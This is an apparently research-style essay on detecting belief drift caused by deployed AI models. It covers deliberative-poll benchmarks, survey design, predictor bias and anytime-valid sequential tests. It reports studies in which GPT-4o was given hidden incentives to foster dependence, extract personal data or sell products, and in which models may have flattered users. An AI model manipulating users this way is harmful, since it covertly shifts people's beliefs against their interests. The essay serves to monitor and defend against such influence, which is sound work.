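A comparison group shows what would otherwise have happened, which may be no better than what happens with the assistant. DeliberationBench instead uses an arguably good standard, the Deliberative Poll, which James Fishkin developed at Stanford. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in moderated small groups, question competing experts, and then answer the survey again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about which way opinion should move could still accept this process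 as a legitimate way to change it.

The study used 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The topics included taxes, energy, voting rules and the design of AI chatbots. Each of the 4,088 participants rated the proposals on one topic, talked with a model, and rated them again. The six models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, had no instructions to persuade. Three-quarters of the participants were assigned to discuss their topic, and the rest to discuss travel. The travel conversations were an important control because half of the topics concerned chatbots, and using one might itself change people's views about them.

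Average changes after the policy conversations tended to be in the same direction as those after deliberation. The association was statistically significant for the questions on US politics (p = 0.02) and for those on chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so contact with a chatbot doesn't explain the result.

The standard deviation of opinions on the political questions rose by 0.11 on the 0 to 10 scale after the policy conversations, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. The rise was significant (p < 0.01), but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and did not measurably change after the policy conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that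 the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but their analysis can't confirm this.

The association between the two sets of shifts is a much weaker property than the null U = D. A correlation across proposals stays the same if an assistant adds a point to every answer, or if it moves people three times as far as deliberation does. To detect drift on a single question, an auditor would have to compare the sizes of the two shifts, but the polls have only 393 to 962 participants each. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 22 points on the 0 to 100 scale, a poll of 523 people would measure the average shift with a standard error of about one point. Including more chatbot users in the test would not reduce that error.

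Hewitt and colleagues also warn against using the benchmark as a target for training models. Shifts that match the benchmark don't show that an assistant changed minds the way deliberation does, and some influence could be better for users than deliberation. A developer who trained a model on the shifts would reward it for moving users to the deliberators' conclusions, whether or not it gave them the deliberators' reasons. The benchmark also goes out of date quickly, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. All their data come from the United States.

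### Objections to deliberative polls

The best-documented of the four polls took place in Dallas in 2019. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that 523 registered voters spent a long weekend there, while a control group of 844 answered essentially the same surveys at home. On the most polarised proposals, participants moved left on average in four policy areas and right on the economy.

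These shifts may reflect the briefing materials rather than the public's considered views. The organisers' main safeguard was to have a politically mixed advisory committee check the materials for balance and accuracy. Opinion also did not move in one direction throughout, which counts in the organisers' favour. But Hewitt and colleagues concede that experts still have to choose the information, and that nobody can do this from a neutral standpoint.

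Another worry is group polarisation, the tendency of people who discuss an issue to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* treats it as a serious problem for deliberation in general. But in Dallas, the average positions of the two parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 most polarised proposals. Mixed groups and moderators probably helped, so polarisation seems a bigger worry for ordinary discussion than for this format.

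In *Fishkin and Luskin reply to Lupia*, Fishkin and Luskin attribute to Skip Lupia the view that ordinary citizens use mental shortcuts to reach the opinions they would hold if they knew much more. If he is right, deliberation should change little, so D is close to zero and the deliberation null is nearly the same as the no-movement null. Fishkin and Luskin answer that evidence from Deliberative Polls contradicts him. The Dallas results support them on this point, because some shifts within a party reached 40 percentage points. Shifts this large show that deliberation changes opinions, but not that the new opinions are better.

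The shifts on policy had also largely faded ten months later. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation is meant to find out what people think when the arguments are fresh. That is a fair answer for a public consultation, but an auditor still has to decide whether to use the initial or the later figure as D. An assistant with a longer-lasting effect could shift beliefs as much as deliberation did at first, and by more ten months later.

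In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) objects to giving such groups political power. She argues that people who did not take part have no reason to expect that the participants decided as they themselves would have with the same information, so asking them to accept the result is asking for "blind deference". Defenders answer that a random sample resembles the public, and that the organisers can publish the participants' reasons for everyone to judge. An alarm that only starts an investigation gives these groups very little political power. But an operator who adjusted an assistant until users moved as the deliberators had would give a few hundred people considerable control over what millions hear.

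### Mirrored questions

An auditor can test whether both sides gain equally without deciding how far opinion should move. For example, half the users could rate their agreement that Labour's tax plan would help the economy, and the other half could rate the same statement about the Conservatives' plan. The null hypothesis is that the assistant changes agreement with the two statements by the same amount.

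This test assumes that the evidence favours the two statements equally. If one plan is better, an honest assistant will fail the test. Political opponents may also disagree about whether two statements are a fair match. An assistant that exaggerates the merits of both plans equally will pass.

No experiment among the persuasion studies tests exactly this null, but Luettgau and colleagues come close. Researching a topic raised their participants' agreement with progressive statements about it and lowered their agreement with conservative ones, by nearly the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine. An auditor who looked only at the chatbot users would have blamed the chatbot, but the similar result with search suggests another cause, such as the material available online or the choice of statements. The deliberators in Dallas would also have failed a test of equal movement.

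Chen and colleagues used a different kind of mirroring in their second experiment, in which four models argued against whatever view each participant already held. This design can show whether a model persuades equally well in both directions when told to, but monitoring requires measuring which way the model leans when nobody has given it a side.

### Questions that later resolve

Some disputed questions, such as whether inflation will be above 3% in December, eventually get an answer. If users state a probability before and after talking with the assistant, the auditor can wait for the answer and check whether their beliefs became more accurate. A null about accuracy is the only one of the six that distinguishes learning from being misled. Anyone who adopts it is choosing accuracy as the standard and trusting whoever announces the answer.

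Measuring how far users moved towards the answer rewards overconfidence. Suppose users give a probability of 60% to each of many claims, and 60% of the claims are true, so their beliefs are perfectly calibrated. An assistant that makes everyone certain of every claim moves them towards the answer by 8 points on average. But their squared error rises from 0.24 to 0.40, which correctly indicates harm.

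The auditor also needs many questions, because even an honest assistant will make users less accurate on some of them. If it gives all users the same piece of evidence on each question, and that evidence is right 60% of the time, users will become less accurate on four questions in ten. The auditor must also wait for the answers, so an alarm about a forecast for next year can't come before next year. And few of the questions that worry people most will ever resolve, so the test could miss an assistant that is scrupulous about inflation but slanted about abortion.

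Measuring accuracy can also miss attempts at influence. In a separate study of 1,711 people by Luettgau and colleagues, some participants used a GPT-4o model instructed to flatter them or to argue for a randomly chosen side. The study found no difference between these participants and users of the standard model in what they believed about true and false statements, possibly because pushes in random directions tend to cancel out in an average. An accuracy measure would also count it as a success if the assistant manipulated a user into a true belief.

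### One dataset under several nulls

Suppose 50,000 users talk with an assistant about a policy, and their average agreement rises by 2.0 points. A comparison group of the same size uses a search engine, and its average rises by 1.5 points. The tolerance is 1 point, and a Deliberative Poll on the same policy moved people by 3 points. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 22 points, the standard error is about 0.10 for the users' average change and about 0.14 for the difference between the groups.

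| Null hypothesis | Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No movement | 2.0 against 0 | Falls |
| No difference from the search group | 0.5 against 0 | Falls |
| Difference of at most 1 point | 0.5 against 1 | Stands |
| Same movement as deliberation | 2.0 against 3 | Falls if the 3 is exact |

The data reject the no-movement null by a wide margin, but three-quarters of the movement also occurred in the search group. They do not reject the tolerance null, and the operator can go further and claim that the drift relative to search is less than one point, because a 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 0.8, entirely inside the tolerance band.

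That conclusion depends on using a search engine as the comparison. If the comparison group had instead held no conversation and moved by only 0.2 points, the difference would be 1.8 points and the test would reject the tolerance null, even though the assistant and users were the same.

The deliberation null is awkward because an assistant can fail it by influencing people too little. If the 3 comes from a poll of 523 people, its standard error is about one point, so it is compatible with 2.0 and the null stands after all. But the search group moved by 1.5 points, so the assistant may not have caused all of the 2.0. If the deliberators' own control group did not move, the fair comparison is between 0.5 for the assistant and 3 for deliberation. The assistant then fails, and its operator could fix this only by making it more persuasive. A one-sided null is better for a drift alarm. Under that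 null, the assistant moves users no further than deliberation does (U − C ≤ D), and these figures do not reject it.

The other two nulls need more data. Suppose that on a mirrored statement the users moved by 0.6 points and the search group by 0.1. The users' raw changes of 2.0 and 0.6 points look like political bias, but the assistant's effect is 0.5 points on both statements, so the auditor can't reject the null of equal movement. If the question later resolves, the auditor will learn whether users became more accurate on it, but one question is too little evidence to reject the accuracy null.

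### Fixing the choice before the data arrive

With this many options, an operator who wants to avoid a rejection or a critic who wants one can usually find a suitable null after seeing the results. Both should commit to a written plan before the first observation. The plan should specify the wording of the question, the group of users, the comparison group, the formula for the null, the direction, the tolerance, and how long after the conversation users will answer. A public registry can record the plan's date. Hewitt and colleagues and Chen and colleagues preregistered their experiments in this way, and preregistration is more important for a monitor that runs for years than it was for those experiments.

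For a disputed political question, the tolerance null is probably the best basis for an alarm, with a comparison group whose members do roughly what users would otherwise do. Deliberative polls and mirrored statements seem more useful after an alarm, when investigators want to know what kind of influence they have found.

The direction matters because a test for drift in one direction has more power than a test for both. Choosing whichever direction the data favor doubles the false-alarm rate of a 5% one-sided test. An auditor concerned about both directions can run two one-sided tests, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. The tolerance should come from the consequences of a shift, such as its effect on a vote. If the operator sets it just above the current model's drift, the model will pass because of how the tolerance was chosen. If there is later a good reason to change the plan,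 the new test should start with no accumulated evidence, and the old result should stay on the record.

The operator has to help choose the null hypothesis, because it knows what the service can measure. But it should not decide alone, because it gains from a wide tolerance and from a comparison with its own earlier models. People on both sides of the political question should agree to the plan in advance, since each side may expect honest evidence to favour its own view. The advisory committee of the Dallas poll is a reasonable example to follow. Members with opposing views could approve the questions, the comparison group and the tolerance. For questions about elections, a regulator could set an upper limit on the tolerance.

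Each country probably needs its own committee. Akbulut and colleagues compared participants in India with those in the UK and the US, and found a significant difference in 22 of 24 tests of how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. A tolerance that Americans chose after looking at American data may not suit users in India, who should have their own say in how far an assistant may shift their beliefs.

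## Measuring users' beliefs in a live service

An anytime-valid test limits false alarms about the average of the numbers the operator feeds into it. If users' answers misrepresent their beliefs, an alarm can be statistically correct but wrong about what users think. Careless answers fall on both sides of the truth, so they cancel out over many users and only delay an alarm. Other errors push the average in one direction and create a false drift, which looks more convincing as more answers come in. A few errors shrink a real drift, so the monitor may miss it.

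### The question and its scale

The seven experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) used five-point, seven-point and 101-point scales, and sometimes a yes-or-no outcome. A slider from 0 to 100 is best for monitoring drift, because a user whose view shifts by one point on it would usually tick the same box on a seven-point scale, and the rounding adds noise.

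A slider's starting position can make users' average belief appear to drift when nobody has changed their mind. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used sliders in its exit survey. Most started at the midpoint, and participants had to move them before continuing. Without that rule, a user who clicks past the question is recorded as a 50. If users' average belief is 60 and one in ten skips the second question but not the first, the measured average falls to 59.

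The wording of a question has to stay fixed for the same reason. In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) asked Americans about anti-poverty spending. Support was 17 to 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when the question called the spending "assistance to the poor" instead of "welfare". An operator who improves a question's wording halfway through should therefore start a new stream.

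### Asking before, after or both

The operator can ask users to rate a statement both before and after the conversation, or only afterwards. After-only ratings are noisier because users' opinions already differ widely before the conversation. Suppose, as in the hypothetical service, that the standard deviation is 25 points for ratings and 22 points for individual changes. Adjusting each user's second rating for the first reduces the standard deviation to about 20 points, so the operator needs 38% fewer respondents than with after-only ratings for the same precision.

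But the first answer also affects the second. Jordan and colleagues ran six survey experiments in both forms, on three samples with 13,163 people in total. The effect was smaller with repeated questions in 16 of 18 comparisons, typically by about a fifth. One possible reason is that people want to be consistent with what they said earlier. Jordan and colleagues still recommend repeated questions for most purposes, because the gain in precision usually outweighs the reduction in the effect. In a monitor, the same reduction would make a real shift of 1.2 points look like about one point.

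In a live service, the survey can also prompt conversations that would not have happened otherwise. Someone who has just rated a statement about the minimum wage may go on to ask the assistant about it, and any resulting drift occurs only among surveyed users. A comparison group doesn't fully solve this, because its members also start asking about the minimum wage and the test then compares two groups of prompted users. The operator can check for the problem by giving a random quarter of the sample only the second question. If their answers differ from those of the other users, the first question is having an effect. Skipping the first question also helps with retention, since each extra question gives users another chance to quit. *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design* examines the trade-off between precision and lost participants.

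A service should also ask the second question at the same point in every conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate a statement after every message from a persuasive model. Roughly half barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then partly changed them back. A service that sometimes asks in the middle of a conversation and sometimes at the end will therefore get different averages.

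### Who answers

Selective response is probably the most dangerous source of false drift. Suppose a conversation raises half the users' belief scores by five points and lowers the other half's by five, so the true average change is zero. If 12% of the first half and 8% of the second answer the survey, the average change among respondents is +1 point. Inviting users at random doesn't prevent this, because they still decide whether to answer. A comparison group removes the error only if the same kinds of people answer in both groups. The operator should at least publish each group's response rate and treat an alarm with suspicion if the rates differ.

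An outside auditor with a paid panel gets more complete answers, but from unusual people. In Jordan and colleagues' samples, the median respondent took 30 surveys a month on the recruitment site Prolific and two a month on AmeriSpeak, which recruits its members at random. Quality also varied, and on Lucid, another commercial site, 681 people failed at least two of six quality checks. Some paid respondents also use generative AI to fill in surveys, and in those cases the auditor would be measuring a chatbot's output instead of a person's beliefs.

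### Assigning users to groups

The operator should randomly assign each user to the assistant or the comparison model, keep that assignment for the whole test, and analyse users by assigned group even if they stop using that model or switch to another. If people who dislike the comparison model leave it and the operator drops them from the data, the two groups are no longer comparable, and the difference between them can falsely indicate drift.

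Comparison users may also talk with other companies' chatbots. Suppose the assistant shifts its users' average belief by 1.5 points and other chatbots shift the comparison group's by 0.6 in the same direction. The measured difference is 0.9, within a tolerance of one point. This exposure hides drift if the comparison is supposed to represent life without AI, but it belongs in the measurement if the comparison represents what users would otherwise do.

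Hewitt and colleagues assigned participants' topics at random along with the model, but users of a live service choose their own topics. If only 2% of users discuss the minimum wage and the assistant shifts their beliefs by one point, the average over all users moves by 0.02 points, which is too small to detect. Restricting the test to conversations about the minimum wage can create a false drift, because one assistant may raise the subject more often and so draw different people into discussing it. A better design is to wait until a user raises the topic and then randomly assign that user to an assistant before either one replies. This design misses any influence that begins with the assistant raising the topic, so it needs a small survey of all users alongside it.

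### Asking again later

Many persuasion experiments, including the one by Chen and colleagues, measure attitudes immediately after the conversation. Most of the effect can disappear within months, so a drift measured then may be real but brief. A random subset of users should answer again later.

Some users will not come back to answer again. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a two-session experiment on political argument with a chatbot, 350 of the 527 people who completed the first session also completed the second. Losing a third of the sample at random would only add noise, but if people annoyed by the chatbot were less likely to return, their absence would create a false drift in the average. Answers that arrive late also delay any alarm, but a sequential test can still use them. The monitoring method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution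 shifts* (2021) accepts results that arrive late or in batches.

### Answers given to please, consent and privacy

Users may say what they think the operator wants to hear. If they do so more after talking with the assistant, the survey will show a drift in beliefs that did not happen. The evidence is fairly reassuring. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* reports studies with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the researchers' aim did not change the measured effects, and even paying them to give the expected answers did not consistently change those effects. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that the impact is probably limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. Still, participants in these studies had no relationship with the researcher, whereas some users have talked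 with the same assistant for months, so the assistant should not ask the survey question itself. A World Bank blog post on the same problem in development programmes mentions running the survey at a different time from the programme and having different people run it.

Telling users about the survey can also change the result. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), reading a warning before talking with a persuasive model helped protect participants from persuasion. A consent notice that says "we are checking whether the assistant changes your views" might do the same. The monitor would then find less drift among surveyed users than exists among the rest. The operator can reduce this effect by asking for consent weeks earlier, in general terms, and explaining the details afterwards.

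Political opinions are sensitive, so the operator should store them under a random identifier, apart from users' names. If it also wants to analyse transcripts, it needs permission from every user whose transcripts it reads, including those who never take the survey.

### The PUPPET study

Only some users will answer a survey, but the operator has a transcript of every conversation. Estimating belief changes from transcripts would also be much cheaper. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using a dataset they call PUPPET.

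One study recruited 1,035 people in the US and the UK through Prolific, 72% of whom used AI frequently or daily. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. Participants then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

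The study used three versions of the assistant, one with a harmful incentive, one with a prosocial incentive and one with none. Harmful incentives included making the user dependent on the assistant, extracting personal data and selling products. Each version ran with and without access to a profile of the participant, which made six conditions. Participants did not know about the incentives until the researchers revealed them at the end.

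Beliefs changed by about 16 points on average, counting changes in either direction. The median change was near zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high with a harmful incentive. A replication with 115 people and Gemini 2.5 Flash found changes of almost the same size. The study did not measure whether the changes lasted.

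Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o apply existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to all the transcripts. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the belief change, and none of these was statistically significant. The exception was a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5, with a correlation of 0.14. Counting manipulative transcripts is therefore useful to an operator but doesn't measure belief drift.

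Asking language models to predict the change directly worked better. Four models read each transcript and the participant's first rating, and predicted the second rating. The table shows the results without participants' profiles. Including the profiles made little difference for most models.

| Model | Correlation with actual change | Average size of error, in points | Average error, in points |
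| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

With profiles, GPT-4o's average error was −1.6 points, the largest underestimate of any model. These correlations are well above chance, but the models still predict individual users poorly. Predicting no change for everybody would have given an average absolute error of 15.7 points, slightly lower than Llama's or Gemini's here.

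### How a biased predictor raises an alarm

The average error matters most for monitoring because it does not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose an assistant has no effect on beliefs, and the operator tests Llama's predictions, which average +2.8 points, against a tolerance of one point. After a week with 2,000 conversations a day, the standard error is below 0.2 points, even if the predictions vary as much as real changes do. The average is then more than nine standard errors above the tolerance. Any useful test will raise a false alarm, and an anytime-valid guarantee does not prevent this, because the predictions really do average more than one point. With GPT-4o as the predictor, the bias would instead hide a real upward drift of one point.

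DeepSeek's average error is −0.1, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +1.2, so even 1,035 surveyed conversations are too few to establish that a predictor's bias is smaller than the drift the operator is looking for. The bias may also change over time. If a new version of the assistant writes in a warmer style, the predictor might overestimate how persuaded users are, and a false drift would appear on the day of the update.

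A comparison group would cancel the bias if the predictor made the same average error in both groups, but that assumption is hard to rely on. In PUPPET, Llama's errors were larger when the assistant had a harmful incentive than when it had a prosocial one. Newer models will probably predict better than these four, but a higher correlation would not show that the bias was gone.

Simulated users do not solve this problem. Moore and colleagues had a language model judge how human-like participants seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, an ordinary language model playing a person scored 65, and a simulator that explicitly tracked its beliefs scored 81. But a simulator can seem human even if its average beliefs differ from those of real users. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of simulator changed which models ranked as most persuasive.

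### Correcting predictions with real surveys

The operator can use predictions safely by surveying a random sample of users and measuring how wrong the predictions are. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the simplest version, the operator averages the predictions for the unsurveyed users, then adds the average prediction error among surveyed users (the measured change minus the predicted change).

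Suppose the predicted change averages +2.8 points among 50,000 unsurveyed users and +2.9 among 2,000 surveyed users, whose measured change averages +0.1. The corrected estimate is 2.8 + (0.1 − 2.9) = 0, so the correction removes the false drift.

A more general version, which Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply to machine translation, gives the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

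estimate = measured average + λ × (predicted average, unsurveyed − predicted average, surveyed)

The measured average comes from the surveyed users. A constant bias appears in both predicted averages and cancels, whatever the weight. At λ = 0, the operator ignores the predictions. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is

variance = (σ² / n) × (1 − r² × N / (N + n))

Here n is the number of surveyed users, N the number of unsurveyed users, σ the standard deviation of individual changes, and r the correlation between predicted and measured changes. When N is much larger than n, the predictions reduce the variance by a fraction r². The best correlation in PUPPET was 0.46, which would reduce the variance by at most about 21%. With 2,000 surveyed and 50,000 unsurveyed users, the standard error would fall from 0.49 to 0.44 points. The operator would need a correlation of about 0.71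 to halve the number of surveys.

The real saving would probably be smaller. The models in PUPPET knew each participant's first rating, which an operator doesn't have for users it never surveys. A first rating helps prediction considerably, since someone who starts at 95 can hardly go up. A poorly chosen weight λ also reduces the saving. With λ fixed at 1, Llama's predictions would have cut the variance by only about 6%, compared with 19% at the best weight. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that inaccurate predictions can make an estimate worse.

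The correction removes the predictor's bias only if users who answer the survey represent the same population as those who ignore it, as *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains for a similar estimator. If the two groups differ, the operator subtracts the wrong amount. Prediction-powered estimation can therefore correct for a biased predictor but not for selective response. The assistant's users and the comparison group each need their own survey, because the predictor's bias may differ between them.

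### Correction during continuous monitoring

There are at least two ways to make this correction anytime-valid. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, apply it to each bet. Let e(y) be the factor by which the gambler's fortune would change if a user's measured change were y. The operator surveys the user with a known probability π and multiplies the fortune by

e(prediction) + [e(answer) − e(prediction)] × (1/π if surveyed, 0 if not)

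The operator calculates the bet's payoff from the prediction alone if a user is not surveyed. If the user is surveyed, the operator adds a correction, scaled up to account for the users it did not survey. The average payoff over the random choice of whom to survey equals the payoff on the real answer, so a biased predictor cannot make the bet profitable on average when the null hypothesis is true. The operator may retrain the predictor during the test as long as it uses only past data.

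With this correction, bets have to be small, or the fortune could become negative. If the operator surveys one user in fifty, a bet that can win or lose equal amounts may risk only about 1% of the fortune. The formula also requires the true probability of getting an answer, which the operator doesn't know if invited users can decline.

The second approach works with batches, such as a day's or a week's conversations. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes a corrected estimate for each batch and averages the estimates over time. The method raises an alarm when an anytime-valid lower bound on this running average exceeds the normal level by more than a tolerance. Every batch needs some real answers, and the weight λ for a batch may depend only on earlier batches. The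 paper tests the method on image classification, language model monitoring and a telecommunications task. Nobody appears to have used either approach on users' beliefs.

Software for the batch method already exists. GLIDE's documentation page *Monitors* describes a tool that takes real and predicted values for each batch, a fixed threshold and a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The values must be between 0 and 1, so an operator would convert a change of −100 to 0, no change to 0.5 and a one-point rise to 0.505. The page describes a test of one average against a threshold, so an operator with a comparison group would have to enter the rescaled difference between the groups.

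An average over the whole history also reacts slowly. If beliefs are stable for 100 weeks and then drift by 1.5 points, the running average takes another 200 weeks to move by one point. GLIDE recommends averaging only recent batches when a quick reaction matters.

### What the test should receive

Each entry in the data should be one user's change on one question over a fixed interval. Counting every conversation separately would be a mistake, because the same person's answers resemble each other. Suppose 200 users each contribute ten measurements, and two changes from the same user have a correlation of 0.3. The 2,000 measurements then carry about as much information as 540 independent ones. A test that treats all 2,000 as independent underestimates the standard error by almost half, so it raises too many false alarms even though repeat users do not bias the average.

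An operator that wants several answers from each person can use the method in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models with Clustered Outcomes* (Lindon, 2026). The method treats all of a user's answers as one unit, makes no assumption about how they depend on each other, and updates the evidence only when the unit is complete. A regular chatbot user keeps adding answers, so the operator has to set a cutoff, such as the end of the user's first 30 days. A later cutoff captures more of the effect of repeated conversations but delays the alarm.

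Users should not switch groups during a test. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that estimates can be biased when the same people experience two conditions in turn and the first has a lasting effect. Suppose an assistant moves users' beliefs by one point and the effect persists, while the comparison condition has no lasting effect. Averaging the estimated effects from the two periods gives only half a point. Testing for carryover first is a poor safeguard because that test has less power than the test for the effect itself.

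If answers enter the test as they arrive, those from keen users come first, and the early data can show a false drift. The operator should instead batch users by the date their interval ends, give them, say, three days to answer, and enter each batch's answers together at the deadline. Comparing the two groups within each batch also removes the effect of news that reaches both.

Finally, each record should show what the operator knew at each stage:

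| Stage | What the operator fixes or records |
| --- | --- |
| Before the test | Question wording, comparison group, tolerance, length of the interval, deadline for answers |
| Before a user's interval begins | Random identifier, group, probability of being surveyed, first rating if the user gives one |
| Before the batch's final answers arrive | Version of the predictor, weight λ, size of the bet |
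| At the deadline | Second rating or a note that it is missing, predicted change |

The predictor may use the transcripts in the current batch, but the analyst must choose its version, the weight and the bet using only earlier batches. An analyst who sets the weight after seeing a batch's answers can pick the weight that makes the drift look largest, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

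## Building a test that stays valid at every look

After each deadline, the operator has a new measurement of each user's change in belief and needs a rule for deciding whether to raise an alarm or continue monitoring. The rule can be built from bets against the null hypothesis, but only if the operator can work out fair odds and sensible stakes. The oldest test of this kind uses a likelihood ratio to set both.

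### Wald's test and its two boundaries

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) in the 1940s. It compares two exact descriptions of the data. For the hypothetical service, one could be that changes in belief follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the other that they follow a bell curve centred on 1 point, both with a standard deviation of 22 points. The likelihood ratio of an observed change d is its probability under the second description divided by its probability under the first. For these two bell curves it works out as

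likelihood ratio = exp((d − 0.5) / 484)

where 484 is 22 squared. A rise of 12 points has a ratio of 1.024, and a fall of 5 points has a ratio of 0.989. Wald multiplies the ratios together as the data arrive and stops when the product leaves a fixed interval. At the upper boundary, A, the test declares a drift. At the lower boundary, B, it accepts that there is none.

When the product reaches A, the data are at least A times as probable with the drift as without it, so the power of the test is at least A times the false-alarm rate α. If β is the chance of missing the drift, then α ≤ (1 − β) / A, and the same argument at the lower boundary gives β ≤ B × (1 − α). Wald treated both as equalities because the product usually goes only slightly past a boundary. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, A is 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 and B is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21. If one of the two descriptions is exactly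 right, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

The lower boundary is a problem for a monitor because the test ends once it accepts "no drift", and drift could begin the next day. The operator can remove this boundary and raise the upper one to 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% limit. The test can then only raise an alarm or continue, so it can no longer produce a result that clears the assistant. Ramdas and colleagues compare tests of this kind to the "power-one tests" that Darling and Robbins proposed in 1968, which are certain to detect a real effect eventually.

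The likelihood ratio also requires the exact distribution of the data, and belief changes don't follow a bell curve. Many users' beliefs don't change at all, and no belief can go above 100. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a one-boundary test for language model outputs that has the same problem. A verifier scores each partial output, and the test compares how probable the scores are for incorrect and for correct answers. With a finite calibration sample, the exact guarantee weakens to one that holds with high probability.

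### E-values and Ville's inequality

If the no-drift description is true, the expected value of the likelihood ratio is 1. Multiplying each possible ratio by its probability without drift cancels the denominator and leaves its probability with drift, and these probabilities add up to 1. This property makes the ratio an e-value and is enough to limit false alarms. Other e-values don't require an exact description of the data. They only have to be nonnegative and have an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution that the null hypothesis allows.

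A test martingale extends this over time. It starts at 1, and each new observation multiplies it by a factor. If the null is true, the expected value of that factor, given the earlier observations, is 1. If that expected value can also be below 1, the product is a test supermartingale. Both describe the wealth of a gambler who reinvests everything.

It matters that the operator reinvests the winnings. Suppose the operator instead bets a fresh dollar every day at odds that pay $20 with a probability of 5% under the null, and nothing otherwise. Each day's payoff is an e-value, but the chance under the null that at least one payoff reaches 20 within 30 days is 79%. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that a sequence of e-values is not generally valid when someone picks the stopping day by looking at the data. The running product is valid as long as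 each factor is fair given the past.

The proof goes back to Jean Ville in 1939. Suppose a gambler stops betting once their wealth reaches 1/α, or on day n if it hasn't reached 1/α by then. Wealth stays the same after the gambler stops, so every step still has an expected factor of at most 1, and expected wealth on day n is at most 1. Let P be the chance that the gambler has reached 1/α by day n. The gambler holds at least 1/α if they reached it and at least 0 otherwise, so expected wealth is at least P/α. Therefore P/α ≤ 1, which means P ≤ α. This limit doesn't depend on n, so it holds however long the monitoring lasts.

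This result, Ville's inequality, limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) show in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that such a limit is equivalent to limiting the chance of an error at whatever moment someone chooses to stop. The limit also holds for moments picked in hindsight, so an auditor who stops in June can go back and check what the evidence was in April.

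Wealth can fall again after an alarm. If it reaches 25 on Monday and drops to 14 by Friday, the alarm stands, because the false-alarm guarantee covers every look. But an operator who reports on Friday should give the e-value as 14, because the highest wealth so far is not an e-value. However, 1 divided by the highest wealth is a valid p-value at every look, here 0.04.

### A bet on belief changes

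The operator can now build a test for belief changes that needs no bell curve. On a scale from 0 to 100, a user's change lies between −100 and +100. Dividing it by 100 gives a number D between −1 and 1. After each user, the gambler's wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × D)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the operator must choose before seeing D. It must be at least 0, which stakes nothing, and below 1. At λ = 1, a single user who fell from 100 to 0 would reduce the wealth to zero, and it would stay there however strong the later evidence was.

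The null hypothesis is that the average change is zero or below. Whatever the gambler has seen so far, the next factor has an expected value of 1 + λ × (expected D). Under the null, the expected D is at most 0, and λ is not negative, so the factor's expected value is at most 1. The wealth is a test supermartingale, and Ville's inequality limits the chance of it ever reaching 20 to 5%. The proof needs only the bounds on D and an average of at most zero given the past, so it doesn't require knowing D's distribution or standard deviation.

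Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, analyse this kind of bet for data between 0 and 1 and prove that every test martingale for a fixed average of bounded data has this form. An operator who wants an exact test of this kind therefore only has to decide how to choose λ.

Wealth multiplies, so the sensible aim is to make its logarithm grow as fast as possible. For small bets, the logarithm of one factor is close to λD − λ²D²/2. If D has mean μ and variance σ², this averages λμ − λ²(σ² + μ²)/2, which is largest at

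λ = μ / (σ² + μ²)

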